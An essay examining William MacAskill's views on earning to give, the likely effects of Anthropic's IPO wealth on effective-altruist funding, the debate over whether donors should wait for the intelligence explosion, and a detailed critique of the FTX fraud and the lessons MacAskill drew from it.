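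MacAskill was more specific about jobs in an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He wanted more people to work on the character of AI systems, such as how they behave when they advise a voter or when someone asks them to help with a coup. His other priorities were the rights and welfare of AIs, ways to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and the hardest part of alignment, aligning systems far more capable than today's. He thinks almost nobody takes AI welfare seriously yet, and most companies have too few people working on character.

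These are close to the subjects he studies at Forethought, a research organisation, so it's not surprising that he finds them neglected. He also thinks effective altruism is still worth building, because such strange problems need careful people willing to think about them. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, said in 2025 that it would put less effort into building that community.

### What Anthropic's money does to other donations

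In 2015 MacAskill could point to one foundation with a few billion dollars, but the sums are now much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and many of its founders and early staff have ties to effective altruism. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the stock set aside for good causes at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds about $74 billion of that. The other $70 billion or so is made up of shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions, which are three to one for longer-serving staff. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the promise isn't legally binding and the total excludes it.

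Nobody knows how much of this will go to the causes that effective altruists favour. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company has mentioned dealing with AI's effects on jobs as one use for its fund. According to MacAskill's interview with Wiblin, all effective giving came to about $1.8 billion in the previous year. If even a tenth of the $70 billion went to the same causes over ten years, it would increase that total by $700 million a year, or nearly 40%. If half did, the total would almost triple.

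In *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026), Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expected direct work to become more valuable relative to earning to give, especially founding organisations that could later absorb a lot of money. If funding in a field doubles, the next project might be only half as cost-effective. If $100,000 used to do as much good as seven of Jane and Joe's papers, it would then do as much as three and a half, and Joe should write papers instead of earning to give.

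For people who already have money, the same reasoning favours giving it soon, as Kaufman argued in December 2025. In his example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000, which you can give now or split evenly between the two years. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but giving it next year would raise that year's budget by only 1%. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the budget, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good now. Kaufman also thought that early money helps organisations like the one he runs prepare to use the later money, since they take time to grow.

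Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some may never give what they intended. Leif Wenar, a philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that he mostly trusts them to keep their word, but other critics expect their values to drift as they get richer.

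The new money won't reach every cause either, which leaves room for donors who earn their money elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts no donations from AI companies or their executives. Transformer wrote that groups campaigning to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, were unlikely to get much from people whose wealth depends on it. Anschell noted that American law caps what any one person can give to a political candidate, so a billionaire can't simply replace a thousand ordinary donors. Cash transfers to poor households can still absorb a lot of money, as MacAskill said in 2015. In 2016 he warned about relying on one big funder, Open Philanthropy, and the same warnings now apply to relying on Anthropic's staff.

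Anthropic's wealth also makes the choice MacAskill described in 2016 less clear. A researcher who chose direct work by joining the company early to work on safety may now have more money to give away than most traders.

### Should donors wait for better AI?

MacAskill's recent advice to very rich donors goes against Kaufman's. In a July 2026 discussion for Forethought, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that large donors should invest now and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. Once AI can fully replace human workers, donors will also be able to pay for research without having to find researchers.

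That second claim bears on the 2015 advice. 80,000 Hours turned away from earning to give largely because organisations couldn't find enough good people to spend money on. If donors can buy as much skilled labour as they can afford, that shortage disappears and money becomes the limit again. MacAskill doesn't conclude that graduates should go back to taking jobs on Wall Street, and he and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

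In August, the funding platform Manifund published a reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. By Manifund's account, MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5% of her budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund thought 30 to 50% was closer. High returns don't help a donor much if everyone else's money grows just as fast. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until it has grown to $10 billion, the AI fortunes still tied up in stock will also have grown tenfold and will be paying out $1 trillion a year, so her share will fall to about 1%. Manifund also argued that organisations and donors need years of practice, and that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to very capable AIs comes close to letting them take over.

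Manifund would gain from earlier giving and proposed itself as a recipient of $100 million, but its point about shares, which Kaufman also makes, is a good one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the percentages. MacAskill accepts that spending now to make later giving faster and more effective will often be the best option. He also worries that his whole case for waiting could fail if people can only learn to give well by trying things in the real world, because extra AI labour wouldn't speed that up much.

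In October 2026, MacAskill returned to the subject with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*. They discussed paying for AI labour during the intelligence explosion and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. Donors who delegate need capable people to do the giving for them, and that is direct work.

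## What MacAskill reconsidered after the collapse of FTX

In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was considering earning to give, politics or journalism. Bankman-Fried cared mainly about animals in factory farms. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, had brought him up to judge actions by their consequences. After lunch he went to MacAskill's talk on careers, and six months later he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. Bankman-Fried impressed MacAskill, who had met many people who nodded along to his arguments and then did nothing. MacAskill told this story to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2024) in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*

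Bankman-Fried went on to start Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 FTX, an exchange where others could trade it. In early 2021, after FTX had made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, MacAskill got back in touch to ask whether he still planned to give the money away. In 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser to the Future Fund, the part of Bankman-Fried's foundation that worked on threats to humanity's survival. He advised on strategy and hiring, and pushed for a name without "FTX" in it because he didn't want to tie the foundation to a crypto company. He also tried to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, because Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment.

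FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it couldn't pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. Bankman-Fried had been moving their money to Alameda. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). The appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*), and that request appears to be pending.

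### The biggest success story

Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried seemed to prove that earning to give worked. Donations are fat-tailed, so a few very large donors supply most of the money and the mean donor gives far more than the median one. Forbes had estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion. An employee of Forethought later compiled MacAskill's statements about him from those years. MacAskill called him the biggest success story for earning to give, and told several interviewers that Bankman-Fried planned to give away 99% of his wealth. He told one that Bankman-Fried was on course to give more than anyone in history had before the age of 35, in significant part because he and MacAskill had met.

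MacAskill had used Bankman-Fried's fortune to argue for taking best-case outcomes seriously. About 7,000 people had signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, a charity MacAskill co-founded whose members promise to donate part of their income. He calculated that if Bankman-Fried gave his whole fortune and no other member gave anything, the average pledge would still be worth $2 million, about 30 times an early estimate that he remembered people calling too optimistic. Because the calculation counted only Bankman-Fried's donations, the result fell to a tiny fraction of that once his fortune disappeared.

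### Why donors might take bigger risks

MacAskill also thought donors should take more risks than people who earn for themselves. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said an extra $100,000 a year makes a great difference to your own life if you earn $100,000, but much less if you earn $1 million. If you give the extra money away, it plausibly matters about equally in either case, because it pays for the same amount of good work. He told listeners to aim for the best outcomes even though they would probably fail. When Rob Wiblin asked whether people were still taking too few risks, MacAskill said he would expect so.

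MacAskill's example was FTX, which Bankman-Fried had given a 20% chance of success. A 20% chance of Bankman-Fried's $24 billion fortune has an expected value of $4.8 billion, 240 times the $20 million that Christiano thought a talented person might earn over a career in finance. Leaving Jane Street looks like an easy decision on those numbers, but MacAskill was using the fortune of someone who had already succeeded, and few successful founders make that much.

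This reasoning can lead to almost certain ruin when someone applies it repeatedly. Greenberg recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he would bet the entire world if the odds were slightly in his favour. Suppose a donor can stake all her money on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. If every dollar does the same amount of good, she should accept, because the bet raises her expected donations by 2%. She should accept the next bet for the same reason. After ten bets, her expected donations are 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that she has any money left is about 1 in 840.

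This conclusion assumes that each dollar does about the same good, which is true only while a donor gives little compared with what her cause already receives. Bankman-Fried was willing to give more than a billion dollars a year if he could find suitable projects. At that scale the best projects run out, so the second billion does less good than the first and isn't worth as much risk.

MacAskill's calculation also counts failure as giving nothing, but a founder who holds other people's money can do much worse. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and would have repaid everyone in time. The writer Molly White reports that FTX's stake in Anthropic did become very valuable after the collapse and helped pay customers back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as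 he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. This seems right morally as well as legally, since the customers had never agreed to take that risk.

### Did a calculation cause the fraud?

MacAskill made his first long statement on Twitter in November 2022, before he was certain what had happened. He wrote that if FTX's leaders had deceived people and misused their money, they had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He quoted passages from his own book and from others in the movement rejecting the idea that good ends justify any means. He also admitted that he had considered the risk of someone using the movement's ideas to do harm speculative and unlikely, and that he had probably been wrong.

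He then said little in public for over a year, partly on legal advice and partly because Effective Ventures, a charity he had co-founded, was investigating its links with FTX. In spring 2024 he discussed the collapse with Greenberg and with the podcaster Sam Harris, and posted a set of comments, *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), on the EA Forum.

MacAskill told Greenberg he had feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet titled something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". He now doubts that anyone made such a calculation, because the fraud was a terrible idea even for a utilitarian and what he has learned about it doesn't look like a careful plan. He also relies on *Why They Do It*, in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argues that executives seldom weigh costs and benefits before committing fraud. They often drift into it with little thought, and nobody around them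 pushes back.

The argument that fraud was bad even for a utilitarian is weak evidence, because an overconfident person can get the calculation wrong, and MacAskill describes Bankman-Fried as very overconfident. The mistake would also have been easy to make. By the 80-to-1 estimate for malaria donations in MacAskill and Todd's guide to harmful jobs, about $140 million in donations would make up for $11 billion in losses, and Bankman-Fried planned to give about $100 million in 2022 alone. That calculation leaves out the people who lost their life savings, the charities whose funding disappeared, and the damage to every honest donor's reputation. The guide avoids the problem by ruling out fraud regardless of the expected benefit.

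MacAskill takes less direct explanations more seriously. One is moral licensing, in which someone who gives a lot may feel entitled to behave badly elsewhere, though he isn't sure the experiments hold up. He also worries that Bankman-Fried paid too little attention to what could go wrong. This worry is more closely connected to earning to give than MacAskill suggests, because he had told donors to be less cautious than other people.

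### Governance and trust

FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill thinks knowing this would have helped much more than collecting opinions of Bankman-Fried's character. People often admire fraudsters until the fraud comes out. Bernie Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange.

Greenberg put more weight on character. He thinks it multiplies the effect of incentives, and that some traits might make a person in Bankman-Fried's position five or ten times as likely to commit a massive fraud. He suspects that Bankman-Fried feels little or no guilt or emotional empathy. MacAskill agreed that traits probably matter that much but thought they were hard to measure, whereas anyone can ask whether a company has a board. That ease is a good reason to ask, and it makes not asking harder to excuse. A commenter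 on *Personal reflections on FTX* asked whether MacAskill or anyone at the foundation had done so in 2021. MacAskill draws the same lesson for AI companies, where he thinks oversight and incentives matter more than whether the people in charge worry about the risks.

His other main lesson is to assume that people in effective altruism are about average in traits such as honesty unless he has evidence otherwise. He says he had been too quick to trust people because they seemed to be on the same side, and that Bankman-Fried's success had created a halo effect. A crypto investor outside the movement called Bankman-Fried "a god" when MacAskill asked about him before joining the Future Fund.

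MacAskill also changed how he presents effective altruism. He used to stress what was distinctive about it and correct people afterwards if they confused it with utilitarianism. He now wants to put common-sense rules against lying and stealing at the centre. He thinks people in the movement should follow such rules more strictly than others do, because outsiders trust them less. He compares this to driving at 30 miles an hour in a 30 zone when everyone else drives at 35. A commenter replied that most people in the movement had been driving at 35 while Bankman-Fried did 60, so the lesson was to stop reckless colleagues.

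MacAskill did not withdraw the argument for earning to give, and the lessons he lists do not include that people should stop doing it. He had already stopped recommending it to most graduates in 2015, seven years before FTX collapsed. He still thinks effective altruism's ideas are true and important enough to defend, and he still gives great weight to consequences, within moral limits. But he gave up his faith in Bankman-Fried and in the good character of people who share his cause. He also plans to stay off boards for a while. In 2022 he was a board member of Effective Ventures, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate, and these roles conflicted after the collapse.

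### The warnings from Alameda

A group left Alameda in early 2018 after trying to buy Bankman-Fried out. Time magazine later reported that some had accused him of misreporting numbers to investors, and quoted a document in which colleagues wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Time also reported that people had taken ethical concerns directly to MacAskill, and that MacAskill had threatened one of them.

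MacAskill recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly, and wanted to double down rather than accept a lower return. MacAskill took this as a dispute over whether the company was well run. He says he contacted the person that he, MacAskill, had supposedly threatened, who remembered a heated conversation but didn't think he had meant to intimidate them. He remembers that conversation being about something else. A commenter asked why his account contained only complaints about business ability when Time had described ethical ones.

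Accounts of the split differ. According to one, people left because Bankman-Fried wouldn't tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. But one of the managers who resigned checked the agenda for their meeting and didn't find this on it.

MacAskill's main defence is that the people who left Alameda seemed to change their minds about it. They had expected it to fail, and it became hugely profitable. Some of them later advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX. One critic replied that this proves nothing, because staying close to FTX gave them access to its money. That is a fair point about the grants, but not about the former colleagues who kept a large part of their savings on FTX. They would have had strong reason to withdraw those savings if they suspected fraud.

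But while the company's success refuted the prediction that it would fail, it didn't show that Bankman-Fried had become more honest or careful. In November 2021, another commenter had estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose money, though he was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. He tried to discuss his worries but found people too busy or too nervous to talk. He also thought many of the concerns may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

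In September 2022, MacAskill heard that FTX was raising money in Saudi Arabia and thought it odd. He asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no. Singh later pleaded guilty. MacAskill says he had only ever heard that Singh was kind, thoughtful and honest.

### Did the movement contribute?

One person replied to MacAskill that effective altruism was purely a victim, since nobody in it had encouraged Bankman-Fried to steal. Ryan Carey, a member of the movement, disagreed. He argued that it had supplied people, money, good publicity and an ideology. He thought a group of mostly effective altruists had committed the fraud, motivated at least partly by reasoning about consequences. He also claimed that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, although they ran less than 0.1% of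 startups. He wanted a more thorough investigation.

Carey's statistic is much less convincing than the rest of his case because it depends on a single fraud. His points about people and publicity are hard to dispute, since MacAskill admits that he introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement and helped improve his reputation, and says he hates having done so. Carey and MacAskill disagree less about ideology than they seem to. MacAskill denies that the movement's principles support fraud, and the principles he cites do forbid it. But he accepts that he should have presented those limits as central, and a young donor who heard mostly about maximising might not have taken them seriously enough.

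### Would the paper's safeguards have worked?

The 2014 paper excluded reprehensible careers, which MacAskill described as typically illegal. Fraud fits that description, but people don't usually choose it as a career at the start. Bankman-Fried's work was reprehensible because of how he did it. The paper lists entrepreneurship among morally innocuous careers, and someone who used the paper to vet his plans would have had little reason to object to trading at Jane Street and could have objected to an exchange only out of a general suspicion of crypto.

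MacAskill did offer safeguards against burnout, failure and corruption. To avoid burning out, a donor could join a community of like-minded people or spend her holidays visiting the projects she funds. If employers in finance wanted someone more ruthless, she could try medicine or flying planes. To make sure she didn't keep the money, she could announce her plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed to give.

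Bankman-Fried had told millions of people that he planned to give his money away, which put pressure on him to donate but not to earn the money honestly. A deed would have had the same weakness, because it would have bound him to donate money that partly belonged to his customers.

Belonging to a like-minded community didn't prevent the fraud either. In 2022 MacAskill told the economist Steven Levitt that his "corruption worry" seemed not to be holding up among committed effective altruists, because their peers would praise them for giving and might shun them if they didn't. But Singh and other early colleagues, who MacAskill believed also planned to give their fortunes away, took part in the fraud. People who share a donor's goals may be less likely to question how she gets the money, and they may depend on it themselves.

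The paper also suggested trying a lucrative job for a year or two to gauge these risks. Bankman-Fried's time at Jane Street was such a trial, and it seemed to go well. But he worked there under supervision, so it couldn't show how he would behave when he was in charge. The split at Alameda was a better test, but people discounted the result once he got rich.

MacAskill used replaceability to defend taking some harmful jobs, but the argument does little to justify harm caused by a founder. If Bankman-Fried had stayed at Jane Street, many of his customers would probably have used another exchange. Some of them might have lost money there too, since fraud is common in poorly regulated industries. But nothing suggests that a rival would have taken $8 billion from them, so most of the harm would not have happened otherwise.

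Most of Bankman-Fried's donations would not have happened without him, because hardly anyone else would have built FTX in order to give the profits away. If a small number of donors give most of the money, earning to give depends mainly on people like him, who run their own companies and may have no one to stop them from misusing customers' money. Kaufman could give away half of what he earned at Google, where his job gave him no access to customers' savings.
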